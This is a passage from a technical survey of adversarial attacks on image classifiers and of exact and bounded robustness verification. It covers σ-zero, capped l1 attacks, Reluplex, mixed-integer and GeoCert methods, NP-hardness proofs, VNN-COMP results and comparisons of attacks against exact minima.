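The attack minimises this sum, divided by the number of input values, plus the score margin. The margin term drops to zero when the label changes, so the attack alternates between causing an error and making the perturbation sparser, without a search over c. Each iteration has four parts:

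1. Compute the gradient and divide it by its largest entry, so that the size of the step does not depend on the steepness of the network.
2. Take a step and clip the pixels to the valid range.
3. Set every change smaller than a threshold τ to zero.
4. Raise τ if the label is wrong, and lower it if the label is correct.

The threshold starts at 0.3, and its adjustments shrink along with the step size. The threshold is essential because, with the smooth function alone, the attack changed all the input values by small amounts.

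The next table gives the median number of changed values (a colour pixel has three) and the average time per image. Brendel and colleagues' attack started from a misclassified image in these tests.

| Network | FMN | Brendel and colleagues' attack | σ-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained against l-infinity attacks | 26 (0.6 s) | 16 (4.7 s) | 11 (0.7 s) |
| CIFAR-10, trained against l1 attacks | 52 (0.2 s) | 34 (5.3 s) | 32 (0.4 s) |
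| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-18 | 12 (0.7 s) | 7 (232 s) | 5 (1.2 s) |
| ImageNet, trained against l-infinity attacks | 58 (4.3 s) | 31 (178 s) | 23 (5.7 s) |

σ-zero improves only slightly on Brendel and colleagues' attack on the second network, but it is more than ten times as fast there and far faster on ImageNet. When Brendel and colleagues' attack had no misclassified image to start from, it often failed to begin, and it found errors for only 14.7% of images on the first network.

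### How concentrated an l1 perturbation must be

In the linear case, the smallest ℓ1 perturbation concentrates the change in the coordinates with the largest weights, as far as the pixel limits allow. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested how far attacks on networks depend on such large changes. They kept the ℓ1 budget B fixed and capped the change to any single value. Under a cap C, an attack that uses its whole budget must change at least B/C values.

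The cap was added to three attacks, FMN and the fixed-budget attacks APGD and SLIDE. After each step, the capped attacks project the perturbation onto the set that satisfies the l1 limit, the cap and the pixel range together. The projection shrinks every change by the same amount λ, sets those that would pass zero to zero, and clips the rest. A one-dimensional search finds λ.

The l1 limits were 4 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 20 on ImageNet. In all 18 combinations of attack and ordinary network, the attack kept at least 95% of its uncapped success under some cap of at most 32 grey levels. Under the tightest such caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success, and the largest change to any value was typically 80% smaller than without a cap. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, APGD kept 95% of its success with a cap of four grey levels. A perturbation that uses the whole l1 limit under this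 cap changes at least 1,275 of about 150,000 values.

These results do not show that the smallest l1 perturbation stays nearly as small under a cap. Without the cap, the attacks fooled the CIFAR-10 networks on 89% to 97% of images at the chosen limit, so many images probably had errors well within it. With the cap, an attack on such an image can spread its changes over less effective pixels and still stay within the limit. Comparing the minimum l1 length with and without the cap would test this more directly.

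Results varied more across adversarially trained networks. On two networks trained against l-infinity attacks, APGD lost more than 5% of its success under every cap tested, while SLIDE stayed within that limit under at least one cap on each network.

The cap has to apply during the search. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, clipping finished perturbations to 16 grey levels lowered the success rate to 46.7% for APGD and 3.8% for FMN, compared with about 92% for both when the cap applied throughout. FMN's success probably falls further because its perturbations end just past the boundary, where removing even a little of the change can restore the correct label.

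On a Vision Transformer for ImageNet, APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 78.75% with a cap of 32 grey levels. Every perturbation allowed under the cap is also allowed without it, so the uncapped attack missed successful perturbations for at least 15% of the images.

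## Exact minima and guaranteed lower bounds

Attacks give only an upper bound on the boundary distance. Because a ReLU network is linear on each of finitely many regions, a long enough search can find the nearest error and prove that none lies closer. Faster methods prove only a lower bound on the distance.

The two-unit network of Beise and colleagues is small enough to show how each method works. Its hidden units receive

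z₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 and z₂ = x₂ − x₁ − 1,

and its score is F = max(0, z₁) − 2 · max(0, z₂) − 1/4. At the origin, where the correct label is "positive", F is 0.75, and the nearest error in the l-infinity norm lies at (−0.6875, 0.6875).

### A certificate from one linear region

The linear formula gives the true minimum if the decision boundary it finds is no farther away than the nearest wall of the input's linear region. Croce and colleagues use the same formula to locate the walls. Each hidden unit contributes a possible wall where its input z changes sign, at a distance of |z(x)| divided by the dual norm of z's gradient.

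At the origin, z₁ is 1 and its gradient (1/2, 1/2) has a dual norm of 1, so its wall is at distance 1. For z₂, the value is −1 and the dual norm is 2, so the wall is at distance 0.5. The linear map around the origin is (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 0.75, and its boundary is at distance 0.75. The z₂ wall is closer than this boundary, so the certificate proves only that there is no error within 0.5, where the linear map is exact. At the input (0.5, −0.5), both walls are at distance 1 and the boundary is at distance 0.75, so the true minimum is 0.75.

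In a network with 10,000 hidden units, the linear region around each input has up to 10,000 boundaries, and the nearest one limits the guaranteed lower bound. Croce and colleagues therefore added a training penalty that pushes both these boundaries and the decision boundary away from the training images. With this penalty, they could compute the exact minimum for up to 99% of test images, depending on the dataset.

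### Binary search with a solver

Reluplex, a solver that Katz and colleagues introduced in 2017, determines whether a network misclassifies any input within distance δ of x. It treats the network as a system of linear equations plus a rule for each ReLU. When the equations alone don't settle the question, it picks a ReLU and checks the "on" and "off" cases separately. It returns either a misclassified input or a proof that none exists within that distance.

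Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used binary search to find the minimum from these answers. An attack supplies the first upper bound, the lower bound starts at zero, and each query halves the gap. In the example, a gradient-sign attack from the origin moves both coordinates down and finds an error at 0.75. Reluplex would then find no error within 0.375, 0.5625 or 0.656, but would find one within 0.703. Ten queries narrow the gap to less than 0.001, the precision Carlini and colleagues used.

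Their MNIST network had three layers of 24 hidden units. For each of ten images, they looked for the smallest perturbation towards each of the nine other labels, which gave 90 tasks per network and norm.

| Network | l-infinity tasks finished | l1 tasks finished |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38 of 90 | 6 of 90 |
| Adversarially trained | 81 of 90 | 64 of 90 |

The l1 norm is harder because Reluplex needs an extra ReLU for each of the 784 pixels to express absolute values. The first upper bound is also larger, so the search takes more queries.

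The tasks that Reluplex finished may not be typical of the rest. For the ordinary network in l-infinity, the minimum perturbation averaged 0.038 on finished tasks, while the smallest perturbation found averaged about 0.078 on unfinished ones. Distant boundaries may be harder for Reluplex to handle, or it may have run out of time before it could shorten those perturbations.

### One binary variable per ReLU

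A mixed-integer program minimises a linear function under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, write the whole search for the nearest error in this form. Suppose a ReLU receives z, outputs y = max(0, z), and z is known to lie between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Four inequalities and a variable a that equals 0 or 1 describe it exactly:

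- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u · a
- y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

If a = 0, the first and third inequalities force y to be 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. If a = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0. A unit whose input cannot change sign within the permitted range is stable and needs no binary variable, because it either outputs zero throughout that range or outputs z throughout it.

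In the example, the attack found an error at 0.75, so the search can stay within that distance of the origin. There z₁ lies between 0.25 and 1.75, so the first unit is stable. Only z₂, which lies between −2.5 and 0.5, needs a binary variable, a. The program minimises ε subject to −ε ≤ x₁ ≤ ε, −ε ≤ x₂ ≤ ε and F ≤ 0. Its minimum is 0.75 with a = 0 and 0.6875 with a = 1, so the boundary distance is 0.6875.

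With many binary variables, trying every combination is impractical. The solver first lets each a take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a linear program whose solution is at most the true minimum. In the example, this lower bound is 0.25. The solver then picks one variable, solves the problem with it fixed at 0 and again with it fixed at 1, and drops either case if its lower bound exceeds the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation found so far. The l1 and l-infinity norms keep the objective linear, while the l2 norm makes it quadratic.

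The tightness of l and u determines how many units are stable and how accurate the linear programs are. Tjeng and colleagues first compute rough limits with interval arithmetic, which adds up the worst cases for each unit separately. They then solve linear programs for tighter limits only where a unit's sign is still undecided. In one test, their verifier took 3.5 seconds per image on average. When they replaced l and u with the symmetric limits −M and M, where M is the larger of |l| and |u|, the average rose to 4,598 seconds.

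The next table gives their results for MNIST networks at an l-infinity radius of 0.1. Certified training, which appears in three rows, minimises a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss.

| Network | Hidden units | Average number not proved stable | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional, certified training | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
| Small convolutional, certified training | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
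| Small convolutional, adversarial training | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| One hidden layer, certified training (another method) | 500 | 298 | 312 s |

The smallest network took the longest, so the total number of units is a poor guide to difficulty. The number of unstable units, which depends on both the training method and the radius, is a better guide. Ruling out some labels in advance also helps. The verifier could do this for about seven of the nine wrong labels with the first two networks, but for none with the last.

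For the small certified network, Tjeng and colleagues found that 4.38% of the test images were misclassified or had a misclassified point within a distance of 0.1, and they proved that the rest had none. Their largest network had 107,496 units, and the solver ran out of time on only 0.31% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 8/255. But that network misclassified 73% of the images before any perturbation.

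### Growing a ball through neighbouring regions

Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019), in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, extend the single-region certificate to as many regions as necessary. Their algorithm, GeoCert, keeps a list of the flat sides, or facets, of the regions it has explored, ordered by distance from the input:

1. Put the facets of the input's own region on the list.
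2. Take the nearest facet off the list. If it is a piece of the decision boundary, stop, because its distance is the minimum.
3. Otherwise, enter the region behind it, add that region's facets to the list, and return to step 2.

In the example, the search starts at the origin with two facets on its list: the wall of z₂ at distance 0.5 and a piece of decision boundary at distance 0.75. The algorithm crosses the wall and finds another piece of decision boundary at distance 0.6875. This is now the nearest facet on the list, so the search ends without exploring anything farther away.

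Crossing a facet almost always switches exactly one hidden unit, so a region can have as many facets as the network has hidden units. Computing the distance to each facet requires solving a linear program for the l-infinity norm or a quadratic program for the l2 norm. GeoCert reduces this work by using a known adversarial example to discard facets that are too far away, but the number of regions inside the ball can still be enormous.

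The distance to the nearest facet on the list is a valid lower bound throughout the search, so GeoCert gives a useful result even if it stops early. Each solver query tests only one radius, and Jordan and colleagues point out that the standard binary search cannot reuse work from earlier queries. *Just-in-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-Type Networks* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a small prototype with a similar aim. It splits the input space only where necessary and keeps upper and lower bounds on the network's output, which become equal on a piece once the network is fully linear there.

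### Why no exact method is always fast

Katz and colleagues proved that checking linear properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Marro and Lombardi proved in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) that it is also NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network misclassifies any input within a given l-infinity distance of a starting input, and they extended the result to other norms. They assume inputs of finite precision, such as ordinary image files. Running the network is enough to check a proposed error, but a fast algorithm that always decides whether one exists could be used to quickly solve every other problem whose solutions are easy to check.

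The proof reduces 3SAT to an attack. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies all of them. The following construction shows the idea. Represent each variable by an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true. The clause above becomes the ReLU

max(0, 1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃),

which is 1 if the assignment violates the clause and 0 if it satisfies it. Inputs between 0 and 1 could cheat, so add a penalty min(xᵢ, 1 − xᵢ) for each variable, which equals xᵢ − 2 · max(0, xᵢ − 1/2). Let P be the sum of all clause terms and penalties. The network outputs label A if P is greater than 1/2 and label B otherwise.

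The l-infinity ball of radius 1/2 around the point (1/2, …, 1/2) contains exactly the inputs whose coordinates all lie between 0 and 1. At its centre, each variable contributes a penalty of 1/2, so with three or more variables the label is A. If the formula has a satisfying assignment, P is 0 at that assignment and the label is B.

If the formula has no satisfying assignment, P is at least 1 throughout the ball. Rounding each coordinate of any input to the nearer of 0 and 1 gives an assignment that violates some clause, so that clause's term is 1. Undoing the rounding lowers the term by at most the total distance its three coordinates move, and the penalties for those coordinates add the same amount back. An error within 1/2 therefore exists exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment.

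This result means that, unless P = NP, every exact algorithm is slow on some networks, but those networks may be very different from trained image classifiers. For the small certified network in the table above, the 121 undecided units have about 10³⁶ possible on-off combinations, yet the solver examined fewer than two cases per image on average. Marro and Lombardi acknowledge that their theorem does not settle the average case.

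Even networks built to encode logical formulas can be easy to verify at moderate sizes. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 networks made from random 3SAT formulas with 2 to 100 variables. Four of the 13 competing verifiers solved all of them.

NP-completeness doesn't rule out a good approximation, but Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved a limit on approximation in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a lower bound on the l1 minimum within a factor of about ln n, where n is the number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9.2. Like NP-completeness, this limit applies to the worst case.

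### Lower bounds from relaxation

A relaxation replaces each ReLU with a simpler set of possible outputs that always includes the true one. If the relaxed network has no error within ε, neither does the real one. One relaxation lets the binary variable a take any value between 0 and 1. The output y can then lie anywhere in the triangle between the ReLU's graph and the straight line joining its endpoints at l and u.

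Weng and colleagues use two parallel lines, which are faster to work with. For an unstable unit,

uz/(u − l) ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Substituting these lines layer by layer gives a linear function of the input that never exceeds the score difference between the correct class and a rival. The smallest value of this function within distance ε of x is its value at x minus ε times the dual norm of its slope. If this minimum is positive for every rival, no input within distance ε of x is misclassified. Because l and u depend on ε, finding the largest radius that passes this test requires a search over ε.

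For the example network and a radius ε between 0.5 and 1, z₂ lies between −1 − 2ε and −1 + 2ε. The upper line then gives F ≥ 1.75 − 3ε, which proves that no error lies within a radius of 0.583.

A verifier can improve the bound by splitting the problem into two cases at an unstable unit. If z₂ ≤ 0, the score is at least 0.75 − ε, so any error is at least 0.75 away. If z₂ ≥ 0, the score is at least 2.75 − 4ε, so any error is at least 0.6875 away. The smaller value, 0.6875, is the exact minimum. Branch and bound repeats such splits, which makes a relaxation method exact with enough time.

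| Method, applied at the origin | What it proves about the boundary distance |
|---|---|
| Single linear region | at least 0.5 |
| Interval arithmetic | at least 0.55 |
| Parallel lines | at least 0.583 |
| Parallel lines with one split | at least 0.6875 |
| Gradient-sign attack | at most 0.75 |

A lower bound and an attack together bracket the minimum. Without the split, the bracket here runs from 0.583 to 0.75, and a wide bracket doesn't show which end is far from the minimum. On small networks, the bounds of Weng and colleagues were two to three times smaller than the minima computed with Reluplex, but took less than a ten-thousandth of the time. Tjeng and colleagues found that the best l-infinity lower bound they compared was less than half the true minimum. Bounds are usually tighter for networks trained to optimise them.

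Robust accuracy can be bounded from both sides in the same way. Images with a lower bound above ε count as robust, images with a known error within ε do not, and the rest are undecided. For Tjeng and colleagues' small certified network, an attack had shown that the error rate at radius 0.1 was at least 4.11%, and an earlier relaxation had shown that it was at most 5.82%. The exact value was 4.38%.

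### The networks that current verifiers can handle

The annual verification competition gives the best overview of current tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight teams and 25 sets of problems. In 2026, 13 verifiers, each running on a single cloud machine with at most one GPU, competed on 30 sets. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds computed on a GPU with branch and bound. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, although many of these did not involve images. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

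The image classifiers in the main track included:

| Networks | Parameters | Input values | Average time limit | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes | 18 of 18 |
| ResNet, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 177 of 200 |
| Two ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| Two vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | about 70,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |

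The VGG-16 result does not mean that exact minima are now available for ImageNet classifiers. Its problems allow changes to anywhere from one pixel to all of them, and Ladner and colleagues do not state the radius. If the radius is small enough, almost every unit is stable and even a huge network is easy to verify. By contrast, the α,β-CROWN team proposed the other three sets of problems in the table and left out the easiest images, so success rates on random images would probably be higher.

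Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but these need confirmation. The competition penalises a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, and the α,β-CROWN team had removed the images on which a strong attack found one. ACT also received ten penalties on other problems for wrong answers or missing counterexamples.

Verification can leave some images undecided even on networks designed for it. Ladner and colleagues report results for α,β-CROWN on seven-layer convolutional networks with certified training, allowing up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images. The last column below includes both the images proved robust and those left unresolved.

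| CIFAR-10 network and l-infinity radius | Accuracy on clean images | Proved robust | Unresolved | Possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04% to 72.62% |
| Wide, 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28% to 74.61% |
| Standard width, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49% to 36.83% |
| Wide, 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60% to 35.92% |

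At 2/255, the standard network has more images proved robust than the wide network, but their ranges overlap, so the wide network could still be more robust.

All these problems concern a fixed radius, so computing the distance to the decision boundary takes several queries at different radii. The hardest queries are usually those with a radius close to the minimum, where a proof holds by only a small margin and any misclassified point lies only just inside the radius. If a query times out, the search may give only lower and upper bounds on the distance.

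Rounding also causes problems, because most verifiers model networks using exact real numbers, while networks run in finite precision. The nearest error lies on the decision boundary, where two scores tie, so a rounding difference can change its label. In the 2026 competition, a counterexample could overrule another tool's proof only if it met the conditions exactly in a fixed software environment. One whose outputs missed the conditions by at most 0.0001 earned full points but could not overrule a proof. The organisers hope to eventually require verifiers to supply proofs that others can check.

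## How far gradient search falls short of the true minimum

Exact solvers compute the true distance to the decision boundary on small networks, so researchers can measure how much an attack overestimates it. A gradient search can miss the true minimum even on a very simple classifier.

### A nearer error behind the input

Let a classifier with two inputs have the score

F(x) = 3 − x₁ − 16 · max(0, 0.75 − ‖x − c‖₂), where c = (−1.5, 0).

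The label is correct where F is positive. The error set has two separate pieces. The larger contains every point with x₁ ≥ 3, and the smaller is a rounded patch around c, a little less than 1 unit wide. For an input at the origin, the nearest error is on the patch's edge at (−1, 0), at a distance of 1.

The patch affects the score only within 0.75 of c, and the origin is 1.5 from c. At the origin, F is 3 and falls at a rate of 1 towards the right, so the gradient directs the search away from the patch. DeepFool's linear formula gives a distance of 3/1 = 3 and leads to (3, 0). Other attacks that start at the origin and follow the gradient also go right. The resulting perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle, as the shortest one should, so checking the angle doesn't reveal the mistake. A fixed-budget attack would wrongly count the input as robust for every ε between 1 and 3.

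*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) gives an example from MNIST. The researchers attacked a picture of an eight with 200 steps of projected gradient descent and ten random restarts, at an l-infinity limit of 0.1. The network still classified the worst picture they found as an eight. An exact solver then found a picture within the same limit that the network classified as a two. The misclassified pictures lay only in a corner of the permitted cube, and the gradients did not lead the attack there.

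### Why random restarts rarely find it

In the two-dimensional example, a search can reach the patch if it starts at a random point near c. The starting points from which small downhill steps lead to the patch are its basin of attraction. All of them lie within 30° of the direction from the input to the nearest error. The same holds in d dimensions if c has −1.5 as its first coordinate and zeros elsewhere, but random directions then almost never fall within 30°:

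| Dimensions | Share of directions within 30° | Share within 85° |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | 47% |
| 3 | 6.7% | 46% |
| 10 | 1 in 3,500 | 40% |
| 100 | 7 × 10⁻³² | 19% |
| 784 (MNIST) | 3 × 10⁻²³⁸ | 0.7% |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 3 × 10⁻⁹²⁷ | 1 in 1.5 million |

Each extra dimension roughly halves the share of directions within 30° of a given one, because the sine of 30° is 1/2. If gradient search could reach a basin only from starts within that angle, the 100,000 restarts that Mądry and colleagues ran on MNIST images would have no realistic chance of finding it. The final losses would cluster tightly, as they did, whether or not a nearer error existed.

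Restarts work better when the basin is very wide. On MNIST, about one random start in 140 would land in a basin that includes every direction within 85° of the nearest error. Croce and Hein note that most attacks benefit from restarts, especially on networks trained for robustness. A random first step can also help by moving the search away from a point where the gradient is a poor guide, as it did for the adversarially trained network studied by Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues.

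Running the same search for longer may not help. In l-infinity, projected gradient descent with a fixed step size moves each pixel by the same amount every time. Suppose the loss along one edge of the permitted cube is highest at 0.1 and the step size is 0.25. A search that reaches 0 then steps to 0.25, back to 0, and so on forever. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, found that such cycles are common when the attack fails. A deterministic search that returns to an earlier point must repeat itself, so they stop it there. On several ImageNet networks, this reduced the number of steps about tenfold without changing the measured robust accuracy. Once a search cycles, more steps from that starting point are useless, but the cube may still contain a misclassified point elsewhere.

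Other kinds of search can find some of the errors that gradients miss. Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, optimised the perturbation directly within one linear region after another. In 17 of 18 experiments, their perturbations were shorter than those from Carlini and Wagner's attack, by up to 9%. *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (2019) used semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation, to attack networks with one hidden layer. On MNIST images that had survived projected gradient descent, it found errors 30% of the time.

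### Flat and misleading gradients

*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) defines gradient masking as a network having gradients that don't usefully point towards the nearest adversarial examples. The two-piece example meets this definition at the origin. Researchers more often use the term for a defence that makes gradients less useful to an attacker without moving adversarial examples farther away.

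Rounding can mask the gradients of very confident networks, a problem that FAB avoids. With two classes and a score margin m, the usual training loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), and its slope with respect to m has magnitude 1/(1 + e^m). At m = 10 this is about 0.00005, and an attack that uses only the signs of the gradient can still work. But in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic the slope rounds to zero once m exceeds about 104, and the attack then cannot move because the sign of zero is zero.

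*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports that gradient search failed on image classifiers for paper ballots. The trained networks often gave one of the two classes a probability of exactly 1, and the attack's gradients vanished. A modified loss based on score differences solved the problem. On another network, an attack's success did not rise steadily with the permitted perturbation size, which is a sign that the search was failing.

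Another warning sign is an attack that does better with less information. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct a picture before classifying it. One of them, Hyperprior, held up well against attacks that used the defence's own gradients, but its accuracy collapsed when the attacker approximated those gradients or used none. For another, CRDR, the attack with the true gradients was the most effective or a close second, as one would expect without masking. At a large l-infinity limit of 16/255, however, an approximate gradient sometimes did better against CRDR too.

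### One attack against exact minima

Carlini and colleagues started each Reluplex search on small MNIST networks from a perturbation found by Carlini and Wagner's attack, so their results also show how far that attack fell short. The table covers only the tasks that finished. Each task pairs an image with a particular wrong label.

| Network and norm | Tasks finished | Attack, mean size | Exact minimum, mean size | Average improvement |
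|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, l-infinity | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, l-infinity | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, l1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, l1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Six tasks are too few to support a conclusion about the ordinary network in l1. In l-infinity, the attack typically missed the true minimum by about 12%. Carlini and colleagues took this as support for Mądry and colleagues' view that gradient attacks come close to the best possible.

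The gap was much larger in many individual cases, where the exact minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's result. The attack's perturbation was therefore 43% to 67% longer than necessary. Poor results also tended to occur together. For one picture of a nine, the exact minima were 21% to 47% smaller than the attack's results across the target labels. In the most extreme cases, gradient descent started by moving away from the nearest error for most targets and settled on a more distant one.

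A test confirmed that gradient descent had missed the known minimum because of its starting point. When the researchers first took a small step from the image towards that minimum, gradient descent went on to find it. Random first steps did not help significantly, as the table of directions would suggest if the basins are narrow.

The unfinished tasks leave the size of the gap uncertain. If we include them, using the smallest perturbation found before time ran out, the average improvement for the ordinary network in l-infinity drops to 6.0%. This implies an improvement of only about 1.9% on the 52 unfinished tasks, which is a lower limit because Reluplex had not yet ruled out smaller perturbations. The binary search also stopped at a precision of 0.001, which is 2.6% of the average minimum of 0.038.

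The attack was more accurate for comparing the two networks. On the 35 tasks that finished for both, adversarial training raised the attack's average l-infinity distance from 0.042 to 0.18 and the exact average from 0.039 to 0.165. Both averages increased a little more than fourfold because the attack overestimated the distance by a similar proportion before and after training. For seven of the 35 tasks, the exact minimum became smaller after adversarial training, by 12.8% on average.

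### Seven attacks against exact minima

Marro and Lombardi repeated the comparison on a much larger scale in 2023 and released the results as the UG100 dataset. They used 2,241 MNIST images and 2,269 CIFAR-10 images, with nine networks for each set, ranging from about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. They measured all distances in l-infinity. For each image, they ran seven attacks and kept the shortest perturbation, then computed the exact minimum with the mixed-integer solver of Tjeng and colleagues.

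The next table shows how far the average distance exceeded the exact one. The pool also includes a second variant of projected gradient descent.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random noise | 414% | 1,207% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 44.4% | 31.8% |
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 6.1% |
| Brendel and colleagues' attack | 18.5% | 509% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 17.5% | 10.7% |
| Projected gradient descent | 11.0% | 19.4% |
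| Best of all seven | 4.09% | 2.21% |

No single attack comes close to the pool of attacks on MNIST, because the attacks tend to fail on different images. Projected gradient descent and Carlini and Wagner's attack together had an excess of 8.0%. Adding Brendel and colleagues' attack reduced the excess to 4.7%, even though that attack alone was worse than either of the other two.

Using a variety of attacks helped more than giving them more computation. With faster settings, the pool's excess was 4.65% on MNIST and 2.04% on CIFAR-10, the latter slightly better than with the slower settings. The faster settings also reduced the excess of Brendel and colleagues' attack on CIFAR-10 from 509% to 51%. The slower version of that attack took more steps but made each one far smaller, so it may have stopped before getting close enough to the image.

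The pool's distance also predicted the exact distance well. A straight-line fit between the two had an average R² of 0.992 on MNIST and 0.997 on CIFAR-10, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Marro and Lombardi point out that an attack that consistently overestimated the distance by 10% would be as useful as an exact one for many purposes, because one could correct for the error.

The correction is a fitted line meant to lie below the true distance for 99% of images. On images left out of the fit, the true distance fell below the line in 0.9% to 1.2% of cases, depending on the network. The correction therefore works well on new images, but fitting it requires exact distances for the same network, which are unavailable for large networks.

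The pool's excess varied between networks, from 0.26% for one CIFAR-10 network to 8.76% for an adversarially trained MNIST network. On the MNIST network, fewer than half the distances were within one grey level of the exact value.

The solver also failed to establish the exact minimum for 12% of the MNIST cases and 16% of the CIFAR-10 cases, which the researchers left out. For one ordinary CIFAR-10 network, they left out 44%. If attacks do worse on the images that are hard to solve, the true excess is larger than the reported one. The solver finished every case for the three smallest CIFAR-10 networks, and the pool's average excess on them was 2.5%, close to the overall figure. This is reassuring, but these networks have only 1,922 parameters each, so it is weak evidence about harder ones.

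### Why the two studies give different numbers

The 12% excess is for a single attack and the 2% to 4% excess is for a pool of seven, so the figures need not conflict. Carlini and Wagner's attack on its own had an excess of 17.5% on Marro and Lombardi's MNIST networks, somewhat more than in the earlier study.

The average excess over the true minimum can be small even though some images have an excess of 30% to 40%. If nine images in ten had an excess of 1% and the tenth had an excess of 32%, the average would be 4.1%. The R² can also stay high, because boundary distances vary so much between images that a few large errors account for only a small part of the variation. These failures have little effect on an average robustness curve, but they can matter a great deal to an attacker or defender concerned with one particular image.

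The tasks also differed, since Carlini and colleagues required a particular wrong label, whereas Marro and Lombardi accepted any. An attack that finds unnecessarily large perturbations for eight of the nine wrong labels can still measure the boundary distance correctly if it finds the smallest perturbation for the nearest label.

Even if an attack finds perturbations only a few percent larger than the true minimum, it could still miss errors at a fixed perturbation budget. On their small certified MNIST network, Tjeng and colleagues found errors that an attack had missed for a further 0.27% of the test images.

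It is uncertain how far these results extend to larger networks. The CIFAR-10 networks in UG100 classified only 32% to 56% of clean images correctly, and networks in use today have thousands of times as many parameters. Lower bounds don't settle the question. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) compared the best bounds from a broad family of relaxations with the distances found by a projected gradient descent attack. On ten CIFAR-10 images, the attack's distances were 1.5 to 2 times the lower bounds for every network tested, so the attack could have been nearly exact or could have overestimated the true minimum by half.

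### Scoring attacks without exact values

For large networks, *AttackBench* replaces the unknown minimum with the shortest perturbation that any tested attack finds for each image. The benchmark covers 20 attacks in 102 implementations and limits each implementation to a total of 2,000 forward and backward passes through the network per image.

Let A be the area under the robustness curve that an attack produces, and A* the area under the curve drawn from the shortest perturbations. Both areas run from zero to ε₀, the size at which the second curve reaches zero. If ρ is the accuracy on clean images, the attack's optimality score is

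(ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*).

A score of 1 means that the attack matched the best known result on every image.

Suppose a network correctly classifies three images and the shortest known perturbations have lengths 1, 2 and 4. Then ε₀ is 4. Because accuracy is 100%, each area is the average of the perturbation lengths, so A* is 7/3. An attack that finds perturbations of lengths 3, 2 and 4 has an area of 3 and a score of (4 − 3)/(4 − 7/3) = 0.6.

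An attack can score 99% and still return perturbations that are 4% too long on average, if ε₀ is five times the average best distance. The most robust image alone determines ε₀, so a single unusual image can raise every attack's score.

No attack averaged 100% across all networks. On CIFAR-10, the best scores were 98.4% in l0, 93.2% in l1, 92.9% in l2 and 97.6% in l-infinity. The choice of software sometimes mattered more than the choice of attack. APGD, a version of projected gradient descent that adapts its step size, scored 97% in l-infinity on ImageNet in one software library and 39.1% in its original implementation, which used a different loss function. For l1 on CIFAR-10, APGD's score fell from 90.9% to about 26% in a library that ran five random starts instead of one and so used up its queries too early.

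### The attack frontier

In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues named the best-of-all-attacks curve the attack frontier. They combined minimum-norm attacks to try to come close to it with at most 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image, counting random restarts and runs aimed at different labels. They chose the combinations on 17 defended networks and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images for each network and norm.

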